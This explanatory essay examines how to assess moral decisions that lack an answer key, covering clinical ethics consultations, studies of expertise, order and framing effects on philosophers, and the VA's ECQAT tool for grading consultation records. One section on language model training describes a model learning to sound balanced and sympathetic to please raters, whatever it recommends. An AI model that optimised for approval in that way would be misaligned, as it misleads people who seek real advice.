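# Assessing the quality of moral decisions when there is no ground truth

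## Why hard moral cases have no answer key

Assessing moral judgment means trying to find out how well a person, a committee or a computer program decides moral questions. Hospitals do this when they choose ethics advisers, and AI developers do it when they test the advice their systems give. In many other fields, assessors can score a judgment against ground truth, a correct answer established independently. A biopsy confirms or refutes a radiologist's reading of a scan, and the next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right. Hard moral questions have no agreed answer of this kind.

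Many moral questions are easy, such as whether to save a drowning child. According to Schechter's *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, a difficult question typically involves several morally relevant considerations that support different answers, and it may be unclear what these considerations are, how strong each is, or how to weigh them. Ignorance of the facts can add to the difficulty, but the question would often still be hard for someone who knew every relevant fact.

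### A patient on a ventilator

A patient lies unconscious on a ventilator with little prospect of recovery, and he left no written instructions. His daughter wants treatment to continue, but a friend reports that he once said he would refuse it. The doctors ask for an ethics consultation, a hospital service in which a trained person or committee advises on morally difficult cases. The adviser has to recommend either continuing treatment or withdrawing it.

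Teachers of clinical ethics use cases much like this one. Cleveland State University's *Ethics Case 5.2* (2025) concerns a man with two adult children who has had a stroke and will probably die within hours or days if doctors remove his breathing tube. He never named anyone to decide for him and has no advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person wants given or withheld. Even a directive would not always help. In the Center for Practical Bioethics' *When is it ethical to override a patients medical wishes* (2025), a 73-year-old man, Mr. Schumann, has been unresponsive for months. Seven years earlier he signed a directive refusing life-sustaining treatment if he were unconscious with no hope of recovery. His family accept that he signed it but insist that he would now want everything done, for their sake. They also receive payment for his care and rely on his pension.

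The outcome of such a decision cannot by itself show whether the decision was right. To call the outcome good or bad, an observer must first choose the goal of treatment, which was the moral question to begin with. Suppose the adviser recommends withdrawal and the patient on the ventilator dies that evening. His death does not count against the recommendation, since everyone expected it. If the doctors instead continue and he lives another three months without waking, whether those months are a success depends on what the treatment was for. *Case and Commentary* (2013), an analysis of a similar dispute in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, makes this point about the word "futile". In that dispute, further intensive care is futile if the goal is the patient's mental and physical recovery, but "extremely effective" if the goal is the daughter's, to keep her mother alive as long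 as possible.

Even if the patient unexpectedly woke and said he was glad to be alive, a recommendation to withdraw treatment might still have been right on the evidence the adviser had. The doctors would learn that their prognosis was too gloomy, and perhaps that the friend had misremembered, and these facts matter. But they don't settle whether the recommendation was right. It is also impossible to compare the two courses of action, because once the doctors switch off the machine, nobody learns what would have happened had they left it on.

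### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Saying that a case has no ground truth could mean that it has a right answer nobody can check. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova, 2014) describes moral skepticism as the view that we lack moral knowledge, and notes that this is "compatible with the existence of objective moral facts". If the ventilator case is like this, two advisers who give opposite recommendations cannot both be right. Each adviser has a true accuracy rate, but nobody can calculate it, so the assessor has to find indirect evidence of it. A proxy measure, something measurable used in place of correctness, is then useful only to the extent that it is connected with the hidden answer.

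The statement could also mean that there is no fact of the matter. Vavova cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that the absence of moral facts best explains why so much moral disagreement never ends. A milder version makes the answer relative to the person who gives it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes theories on which a person's own practical commitments make moral claims true, so the truth may differ between people with different commitments. An assessor who accepts such a view can no longer ask which adviser is closer to a common answer, but can still check whether an adviser got the prognosis wrong, contradicted herself, or reached a conclusion that her own values do not support.

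Or it could mean that several answers are acceptable. One form of value pluralism holds that values can conflict and support different, equally defensible decisions. Hospital practice partly reflects this view, since clinical ethicists commonly work with four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with the Princeton philosopher on their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert note that on some understandings each principle represents a fundamental value that does not reduce to the others. There might still be one correct way to weigh these values, and so only one right answer. But if the ventilator case does permit both options, an assessor who marks one of them wrong is penalising a defensible judgment. Other recommendations would still be plainly unacceptable, such as continuing treatment because the bed earns the hospital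 money. The assessor would have to say where the acceptable range ends, and people may disagree about that too.

The difficulty of a case does not show which of these descriptions fits it, because, as Schechter points out, a difficult moral question may still have an answer. Disagreement does not settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* records that opponents of objective moral truth have often appealed to disagreement, and that others have used it to defend objective moral truth. Hospitals have to make decisions before philosophers resolve this question, so they have reason to prefer findings that hold whichever description is correct. Some findings do. For example, an adviser who misread the patient's chart made a mistake even if there is no moral fact about what the doctors should have done.

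### The missing independent check

Sarah McGrath's *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) gives the most developed argument that moral judgments cannot be tested in the ordinary way. Cosker-Rowland's *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (2019) reconstructs the argument, starting with a disagreement about a train. You believe it leaves at a quarter past the hour, and your friend Alice believes it leaves at half past. If you have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that you are, you do not know when the train leaves. Cosker-Rowland adds that this reason must be independent of the dispute, so you cannot dismiss Alice's belief by repeating the reasoning that led to yours.

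McGrath holds that when people disagree with us about the death penalty, abortion or eating meat, we have no more reason to think they are wrong than to think we are. A widespread consensus on our side could break the tie, but contested questions lack one. The support of experts could also break it, but it is hard to know who the experts are. To identify them, we would need an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" (McGrath, quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*). Weather forecasters have such a check, because anyone can compare their past predictions with the weather that followed, without knowing any meteorology. We have no agreed moral facts with which to compare a person's judgments on contested questions.

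In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath also gives the example of a cobbler. Customers can tell whether shoes are comfortable and durable, whatever theory of shoemaking the cobbler holds. But when two moral philosophers hold rival theories, an observer has to use her own moral judgment to decide which of them is getting things right. Pierson points out that, as a result, someone with poor moral judgment will tend to trust advisers who share the same errors, whereas someone with no sense of direction can still find out who reaches the stadium without getting lost.

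McGrath grants that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but she claims that we cannot identify them. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she argues that this poses a difficulty for those who believe in objective moral truth. If there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we should expect some people to be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer, but it does. In the interview she also calls the contrast with forecasting a difference of degree. Unrest may be some evidence that a society is unjust. And if I have repeatedly come round to your view after further reflection, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree, although I am using my own judgment to assess your record.

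Sherman argues that we can sometimes find reasons to suspect one side of error without an answer key. The people on that side may rely on fallacies or false information, or have an interest in the result. McGrath conceded this in a 2011 reply to the philosopher Nathan King, agreeing that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. Sherman admits that no independent check shows that money distorts moral views in particular, so the argument relies on the distortion it causes in other areas. In Mr. Schumann's case, the adviser has a reason to question his family closely, since their income depends on his survival, but this does not show that they are wrong about what he would want.

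### What easy cases can test

Since McGrath allows for consensus, one could reply that the moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees can serve as an answer key. Vavova's examples are that pain is bad and that we should take care of our children. A test case for hospitals might describe a patient who is awake, well informed and competent, and who has refused a ventilator repeatedly and in writing, with his family's support. An adviser who recommends forcing it on him fails the test. So does one who would withdraw treatment from a patient because the staff find him tiresome.

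Comparing moral decisions with answers that people agree on is a real but partial check, because people can agree on a wrong answer. Sherman discusses the suggestion that most people in history may have found slavery acceptable, which he doubts but does not think absurd. If they did, judges who approved of slavery could have scored well against an answer key based on the consensus of their time.

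Success on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, observes that knowledge of straightforward moral matters is widespread. Nearly everyone knows that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring others. Nearly every candidate should therefore do well on an easy test, so it will hardly separate good judges from ordinary ones. It may also fail to test the ability that matters most. On Schechter's account, a difficult case requires a person to weigh conflicting considerations, and an easy case may involve no such conflict. Vavova adds that difficult questions are often the ones on which evidence is poor or personal and political biases come into play. Someone who reasons well about promises may therefore reason poorly about end-of-life questions.

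An adviser's record on easy moral cases may reveal nothing about how it will decide hard ones. Suppose one adviser always follows the patient's reported wishes and another always follows the closest relative. An assessor gives them twenty cases in which the patient and the relative want the same thing and everyone agrees that the doctors should do it. Both advisers score twenty out of twenty, yet in the ventilator case the first recommends withdrawal and the second recommends continuing. The assessor can tell them apart only by using cases in which the patient and the relative disagree, and many of those have no agreed answer. A forecaster who has only predicted dry days in a desert is similarly untested on storms, but the assessor can wait for a storm and check the forecast against it.

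Failure on easy cases is therefore much more informative than success. If an adviser gets them wrong, the hospital has a strong reason to choose someone else, but even a perfect score is almost no evidence of how well she would judge the ventilator case.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose that a hospital has no answer key and rates its advisers by how many minutes each spends talking with the patient's family. The minutes are a proxy measure. Two clerks time the same conversation and record 40 and 41 minutes, so the measure has high reliability, the degree to which a measure or a judge gives the same result on repetition. Its validity, the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture, could still be low. An adviser could talk with the family for 40 minutes and never ask the patient's friend when the patient refused a ventilator, or what illness he had in mind.

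Poor reliability would have been enough to rule out the measure. If the clerks had recorded 40 minutes and 15, an adviser's rating would have depended on who held the stopwatch. Good reliability shows much less, because an adviser who always follows the closest relative is perfectly reliable in this sense, whether or not her recommendations are good. Philosophers often make a much stronger claim when they use the word. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, calls people reliable when their moral beliefs are accurate.

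Assessors usually establish validity by comparing a measure with ground truth, as when a laboratory checks a quick test for an infection against a slower, definitive one. Without ground truth, they have to argue for validity indirectly. They also cannot measure bias (average error in one direction), because that requires knowing the correct answer, but they can still detect noise (unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same) by comparing the judgments with one another.

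### Decision, reasoning and decider

An assessor also needs to decide whether to judge the decision to continue or withdraw, the reasoning that led to it, or the adviser who will go on to other cases. Quality in one does not ensure quality in the others. An adviser who tosses a coin may pick the right option, while one who questions everyone carefully may recommend the wrong one because the friend lied. A single consultation is also weak evidence of how an adviser will handle the next.

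Reasoning is the easiest of these to fault without an answer key. Lohmar notes that after thinking a moral question through, people often see that their first reaction rested on flimsy information, was partial, or missed an important consideration. They can see this even if they are still unsure what they ought to do. Schechter's minimum standard is that a belief about a difficult case is justified only if the person has some appreciation of the relevant considerations and how they bear on the case, unless the belief rests on testimony or a track record. By that standard, an adviser who never considers whether the friend is credible has reasoned badly, even if withdrawal was the right choice. Meeting the standard does not make a recommendation correct, since two advisers may both take account of the daughter, the friend and the prognosis and still disagree.

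In judging the adviser, it also helps to separate three abilities that Cholbi, following the philosopher Julia Driver, distinguishes. A person may be especially good at reaching correct moral judgments, at acting well, or at understanding the nature of morality. Cholbi compares these with fluency in a language, knowledge of its grammar and the ability to write poetry in it, which need not go together. A hospital that hires an adviser for the quality of her analysis assumes that good analysis leads to good decisions. To test that assumption, it would need some other way to recognise a good decision.

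## Whether experience and credentials show good moral judgment

A hospital that cannot score an ethics adviser's recommendations can still look at her background, such as twenty years of advising on ethical cases or a doctorate in philosophy. These are proxies for good moral judgment, and they are useful only if practice or study improves moral judgment. Practice greatly improves judgment in some occupations and barely improves it in others, and psychologists largely agree on why.

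### When practice produces skill

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree, worked out much of this account together. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often right. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. First, the cues she can observe must have a stable relationship with later events or with the outcomes of possible actions. Second, she must have a chance to learn these relationships through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

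Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Such infections produce early signs, and a nurse soon learns from the test result whether she read them correctly. A stock trader also gets quick feedback, but his work doesn't meet the first condition. If public information could predict a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it, so even decades of practice don't teach him to predict prices.

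People without skill may feel as confident as people with it. While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. An adviser's confidence in her own experience is therefore poor evidence that she has learned anything from it.

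Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. His review, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges. Experts in the first group tend to work with predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to judge things that don't change during the examination.

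Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither she nor her clients can easily tell where her skill ends.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related contrast between "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe kind environments as providing clear and immediate feedback. Weather forecasters work in one, and when they gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. In a wicked environment, the feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed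 that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Each new case would have strengthened his trust in his own judgment.

### What an ethics adviser can learn from practice

The ventilator case from the previous section raises several questions, which differ in how well they meet the two conditions. The medical part is fairly regular because injuries and illnesses of a given kind tend to run a similar course. An adviser could learn to predict which unconscious patients will wake if she finds out what happens to them.

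Often she will not find out. If she thinks a patient's prognosis is hopeless and recommends withdrawing treatment, the patient will die whether or not the prognosis was right. Larrick and Feiler describe the same gap in hiring, where managers see how the people they hired perform but never see how the people they rejected would have performed. The gap is worse for an adviser who is too pessimistic, because each death seems to confirm her judgment, which puts her in much the same position as the typhoid physician.

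She gets better feedback on how people respond to her. Within an hour she can see whether the daughter has calmed down and whether the doctors accept the plan. After many such meetings she may become very skilled at settling disputes, which is useful to a hospital. But a family can accept a bad recommendation, and may do so more readily if the adviser presents it well.

If the question of whether the doctors ought to continue treatment has a hidden right answer, the first condition could hold, because there may be some regularity to learn. For example, a patient's earlier refusal of a ventilator might consistently count in favour of withdrawal. The second condition still fails, because the adviser cannot learn from later events whether she weighed the refusal correctly. If there is no right answer, or if both options are acceptable, practice cannot teach her to find a single correct choice.

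Kahneman and Klein's conditions show that an adviser's years of work are weak evidence about her moral judgment, even if they are good evidence that she can read a chart or run a difficult meeting. The conditions do not show that an experienced adviser reasons badly, because they concern intuition and ethics advisers usually have time to deliberate.

### How many cases advisers see

Many advisers also do too few ethics consultations to learn what they could from them. In a national survey published in 2007, Fox, Myers and Pearlman found that the median number of consultations in a US general hospital was three a year. Fox, Danis and colleagues found the same median in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022), which drew on responses from 462 of 600 randomly sampled hospitals. They questioned the person most actively involved in ethics at each hospital, mostly through an online survey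 in 2017 and 2018.

The mean was 17.1 consultations a year, raised by a few very busy services. One reported 750, while about two thirds reported six or fewer and 14 per cent reported none. Most of the difference is associated with hospital size.

| Hospital beds | Median consultations a year, first survey | Median consultations a year, follow-up | Services with no consultations, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
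| 1–99 | 1 | 1 | 27.3% |
| 100–199 | 3 | 4 | 7.1% |
| 200–299 | 6 | 6 | 3.1% |
| 300–399 | 10 | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 12 | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 15 | 32 | 0% |

Individual advisers see fewer cases than these figures suggest, because colleagues share the work. In the follow-up survey, seven people took part in consultations at the median service that year, and a typical consultation involved four of them. If such a service handles three cases a year, each person works on fewer than two on average, or about 35 over twenty years, few of them alike. At major teaching hospitals, the median was 41 consultations a year, and a single consultant handled nearly half of them alone, so someone there with the same twenty years of experience could have worked on several hundred cases.

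Half of all US general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and these account for few ethics consultations. Fox and colleagues estimate that the national total rose from 35,000 to 68,000 consultations a year between the surveys, almost entirely because of growth in hospitals with at least 400 beds. A patient who receives a consultation is therefore more likely to meet an experienced adviser than the median of three consultations per hospital suggests.

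Fox and colleagues report that some services use their number of consultations as a proxy for quality. That number measures opportunity to practise, but the second condition also requires feedback, which few hospitals collect. Only 19.1 per cent had a formal process for evaluating their service with data on its consultations, down from 28 per cent in the first survey. Among hospitals with such a process, a quarter relied solely on the service's own members to review its cases, and 7.6 per cent mentioned surveying participants.

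Formal credentials are less common than experience. On average, 8 per cent of the people performing consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. About 40 per cent had learned under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and a similar share had learned independently. Nearly half were physicians or nurses. If Kahneman and Klein are right that expertise is fractionated, so that people can be expert in some of their professional tasks but not others, whatever clinical expertise these consultants have need not extend to moral questions. The profession has since added certification and a review of consultants' portfolios, but a qualification can help a hospital only if the people who award it can recognise good judgment.

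### The credentials problem

Suppose a hospital administrator interviews two candidates for the adviser's post and describes the ventilator case to them. One recommends withdrawal and the other recommends continuing. Their answers can help her choose between them only if she already knows which is right, and then she hardly needs an adviser. In 2007 Cholbi named this the credentials problem. People who need a moral expert lack the knowledge to recognise one. If this argument and McGrath's argument about the missing independent check are right, moral experts may still exist, but others cannot identify them.

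In his later work, Cholbi sets stricter requirements for moral expertise, arguing that an expert must know the correct or best moral theory and use it to support her advice. She must be a utilitarian if utilitarianism (the view that the right action produces the most overall well-being) is correct, or a Kantian if Kant's ethics is. On this view, a doctorate in moral philosophy shows that its holder knows the rival theories, but not that she has adopted the right one. Before shortlisting anyone, the administrator would have to settle which theory is correct, a question philosophers have long disputed.

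People can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker grandmasters can see the merit of a champion's move once someone leads them through it. An adviser's explanation can sometimes help the administrator in the same way. For example, an adviser might point out that the friend heard the patient refuse a ventilator while discussing an incurable cancer, and everyone in the room may then realise that the remark does not settle what he would want after a stroke. But chess players agree that the aim is to win the game, and moral decisions have no such clear shared standard. If the adviser concludes that the refusal outweighs the daughter's wishes, the administrator can assess that conclusion only with the moral judgment that she doubted in the first place. She may also believe that an adviser is wise just because they are persuasive.

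Clinical ethicists reply more modestly that their expertise lies in analysing cases and helping people make decisions in hospitals. They need not claim to know moral truths that others miss. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* separates "unproblematic" expertise from a controversial kind. The unproblematic kind is knowledge of ethical theories and arguments, professional guidelines, the research literature and basic law. The controversial kind is the ability to analyse a dilemma, find plausible solutions and justify one as morally good, or at least better than the alternatives.

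Some practitioners describe themselves in similar terms. *Philosophers in research ethics committees* reports interviews with philosophers who help review proposed medical studies. They did not see themselves as ethics experts, because they took an expert to be someone who knows right from wrong better than others do, but they broadly agreed that their background gave them useful skills. In interviews for *The VALUE Study* about the ethics service at the "A. Gemelli" hospital, participants wanted consultants to combine ethics training with solid clinical knowledge. Three said that only a physician should do the job, while three others welcomed philosophers for their analytical way of thinking.

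This reply solves part of the problem. An administrator can check whether a candidate knows the law on surrogate decisions, and a doctor can check whether the candidate understands what a breathing tube does, without either of them knowing the right answer to the ventilator case. It works less well for the controversial kind of expertise. An adviser who says which option is better makes a moral judgment, even if she presents it as analysis. She could partly avoid this by only listing the acceptable options. Fox and colleagues found that services did this in about half of their cases but recommended a single best course of action in 46 per cent.

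### Experiments on philosophers

If training in ethics improves moral judgment, it should at least make people less sensitive to morally irrelevant features. Experimenters can test this without knowing the right answers by giving people the same case in different circumstances and comparing their responses.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave hypothetical cases to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order of the cases. Some were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In all three groups, verdicts shifted by a similar amount depending on which case came first.

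The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 62 per cent of philosophers who read Switch first and 46 per cent of those who read Push first. The order thus seems to have influenced principles that one would expect to guide a philosopher's verdicts on cases.

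Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested for an effect of expertise under more favorable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to reflect, to think of arguments on both sides, and to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. Everyone read Switch and one other boxcar case, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

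Across all participants, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average rating of the same action moved from slightly good to slightly bad. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time if they read Switch first, and 45 per cent of the time if they read Push first. Philosophers shifted about as much as the others. The sample was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups.

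The experimenters also tested framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes in different words. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, while a risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read an equivalent version in which 600 people die under the safe programme. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky programme when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent did when they were worded in terms of people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

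The wording each philosopher saw first was random, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects. The gap of 47 percentage points therefore implies that the wording determined the choice for at least roughly half of these philosophers. This conclusion doesn't depend on which programme is better. If one is better, many philosophers would have chosen wrongly under one of the two descriptions. If both are acceptable, no single choice was a mistake, but the wording still influenced choices that should have been based on reasons. A hospital would not want its adviser's recommendation to depend on whether a doctor says that nine in ten such patients die or that one in ten survives.

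Reflection did not reduce these effects, although it roughly doubled the time participants spent on the boxcar cases. The effects were also no smaller among participants who were familiar with the puzzles or philosophers who called themselves experts on them. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two boxcar cases equally when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42 and 52 per cent. There were few specialists, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so these results do not show that specialising makes people more prone to these effects. But they make it hard to argue that the effects appeared only because the study recruited the wrong philosophers.

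Other experiments have had similar results. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an action differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. Philosophers' judgments differed between the two versions about as much as other people's did, but in the opposite direction.

Defenders of traditional philosophy had argued that irrelevant features sway laypeople but are unlikely to sway trained philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann suggest in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a post about their 2022 study, that this "expertise defence" may only have postponed the problem, since experimenters can easily test the same features on experts. Their study compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five such influences. Some swayed the ethicists too, but in some cases slightly less than they swayed laypeople.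 Training may therefore give a little protection, but far less than the expertise defence needs.

The later study did not replicate every result from 2012. The order of the cases had no clear effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, since 59 per cent endorsed it after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

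Some participants may also have been responding sensibly. One psychologist has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because experts presumably knew the numbers were exact and still showed the full effect. They grant that other explanations of this kind remain possible. Their main result surprised them, and they are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would resist such influences.

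Hospital work differs from these experiments in ways that could matter. An adviser talks to the people involved, consults colleagues and may take days, whereas the philosophers answered alone after a minute or two. Philosophers seem to have the analytical skills that clinical ethicists claim. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were unusually good at evaluating arguments and evidence. This looks like fractionated expertise, in that a philosopher may be very good at finding the flaw in an argument while her first verdict on a case depends on what she read just before it.

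### Argument and criticism as feedback

Philosophers and ethics advisers get a kind of feedback that stock traders and typhoid physicians lack, because colleagues object to their reasoning, often within minutes. This criticism can be quick and clear when it concerns a factual mistake or a gap in reasoning. For example, if an adviser forgets to ask when the patient refused a ventilator, someone at the meeting can point this out, and the adviser will probably remember to ask next time.

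Larrick and Feiler list debate, along with experiments and data analysis, among the ways groups test their ideas. Their history of medicine shows why debate alone may not be enough. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and a young doctor who asked his elders for criticism would have learned how to do it properly but not whether it helped patients. Supervision of ethics advisers carries the same risk. A trainee gets quick feedback, but on the moral question that feedback is her supervisor's opinion, and the supervisor had no better way to check whether it was right.

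Researchers who study experts at work often identify the best performers by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this method if there is also evidence that the consensus reflects objective aspects of performance. Firefighters who say a certain captain would have stopped a fire sooner have watched fires spread under different captains. Ethics advisers who praise a colleague's judgment have seen how she reasons and how she treats families, but they have not seen whether her judgments were right.

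Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, argues that clinical ethics rests mostly on conventional norms that bioethicists agree on, and only rarely on claims about moral truth. If so, an adviser can learn a great deal from criticism, because she can use colleagues' feedback and published guidelines to check whether she has followed the consensus. Her credentials would then be meaningful, but only as evidence that she knows the convention. Shea thinks relying on convention is inadequate, partly because patients and families hold many different moral views and the convention leaves some of their most important questions unanswered.

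An adviser might get feedback without relying on other people by checking whether her judgments are coherent. If she recommends withdrawing treatment from one patient and continuing it for another, she should be able to name a relevant difference between them. If she cannot, she has found a problem in her own views without needing to know the right answer in either case. But she cannot tell from the inconsistency alone which recommendation to change.

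In the order experiments, people who read Push first mostly disapproved of it, and many then gave Switch the same rating. Those who read Switch first tended to approve of it, and their disapproval of Push was only slightly weaker. If the participants were trying to be consistent, the opinions they reached depended partly on which case they read first. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell cite such order effects as evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's moral opinions. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) disputes this, noting that all three papers they rely on are studies of order effects. The shifts may come from anchoring, in which a first answer pulls later ones towards it without any reasoning. Even if reasoning does cause them, a coherent set of opinions can still be wrong. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars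 while her predictions have no connection with what happens.

### Feedback in the training of language models

A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and give advice, gets far more feedback than any hospital ethicist. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, which includes a great deal of moral argument. Developers then train it further on its own answers. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its scores to train the language model towards answers people would choose. In another version, an AI system compares the answers using principles the developer wrote.

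This environment meets both conditions for learning which answers the raters prefer. Their preferences are regular enough for a model to predict, and feedback is fast and plentiful. Whether the model also learns to give good moral advice depends on how reliably the raters prefer such advice. On easy questions they probably do so reliably, since nearly every rater would reject advice to force a ventilator on a competent patient who has refused it.

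Developers can check a model's mathematical solution or program and reward only correct work. In a hard moral case like the ventilator case, they have only the raters' opinion and nothing to check it against. If raters prefer answers that sound balanced and sympathetic, the model will learn to sound that way, whichever option it recommends. Written principles help only up to a point. An AI system can check whether an answer considers the patient's wishes and the daughter's grief, but principles that support both sides do not determine how much weight each deserves.

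Suppose one developer's raters usually side with the closest relative, and another's usually side with the patient's reported wishes. After training, the first model recommends continuing treatment and the second recommends withdrawing it. Both models' scores rise, but the scores give no reason to prefer either recommendation.

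## Grading the written record of an ethics consultation

A hospital can learn little about an adviser's moral judgment from her degrees and years of practice, so it might examine her work instead. Much of that work is conversation, but she usually leaves a written record of the case and her advice. An assessor can grade this record much as a teacher grades an essay on free will, who can mark it down for ignoring an obvious objection whether or not free will exists.

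Hospitals have no standard way of grading the written records of ethics consultations. *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations* (Yoon, Ong and colleagues, 2020) analysed 104 articles on assessing consultations, described the existing methods as piecemeal and found no agreed minimum standards. One of the few tools made for written records comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose ethics centre supports consultation services at about 150 medical centres.

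### How the VA's tool works

*Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* (Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, 2016) introduced a tool, usually shortened to ECQAT, for grading the written record of an ethics consultation. A rater reads the record and judges four elements: the ethics question, the information about the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. The rater then gives the whole record one score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). Scores of 3 and 4 count as acceptable.

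Mary Beth Foglia, one of the developers, says in Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* that every record should contain all four elements, however the hospital organises its consultations. The question focuses the consultation, and the analysis uses the information to justify the recommendations. Other ethicists look for much the same things. *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes* compares three published formats for these records, which all cover similar topics.

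Suppose two advisers handle the ventilator case and both recommend withdrawing treatment. Their records might look like this:

| Element | Poor record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics question | What should we do about this patient? | May the doctors withdraw the ventilator if the patient reportedly refused one but his daughter wants treatment to continue? |
| Case information | Patient unconscious, poor prognosis. Disagreement about treatment. | Two neurologists expect no return of consciousness. The friend heard the patient refuse a ventilator twice, both times after visiting a brother who had spent months on one following a stroke. The daughter never discussed the subject with her father. |
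| Ethical analysis | Autonomy is important. | The daughter's role is to speak for her father, so his wishes carry more weight than her own. A passing remark would be weak evidence of them, but he repeated this one and had a similar illness in mind. |
| Recommendation | Withdraw the ventilator. | Withdraw the ventilator, after a meeting at which the daughter can question the friend's account. |

The first record would probably score 1 and the second 4, although their main advice is the same. A reader of the first cannot tell whether the adviser spoke to the daughter, or even knew about the friend's report. The adviser's remark about autonomy does not help, because the dispute is about what the patient wanted. A doctor who disagrees with the second record can at least find the step he disputes, such as treating two remarks to a friend as enough evidence to end a life.

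A third adviser could learn the same facts and recommend continuing ventilation. She might argue that remarks made after an upsetting visit are rarely a considered refusal, and that the doctors can withdraw the ventilator later but cannot undo a death. If she deals with the friend's evidence as carefully as her colleague did, a rater should give her a 4 too. Equal scores are correct if both options are acceptable. But if only one is right, a wrong recommendation has also received a 4, and a reader could not tell from the scores which one it was.

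US professional standards allow for cases with several acceptable answers. *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, a draft of the standards set by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), states that consultants should identify the acceptable options and give an ethical rationale for each. They should also be careful about recommending a single option when more than one seems acceptable. By that standard, even the strong record has a gap, because the adviser never discusses whether continuing treatment would also be acceptable.

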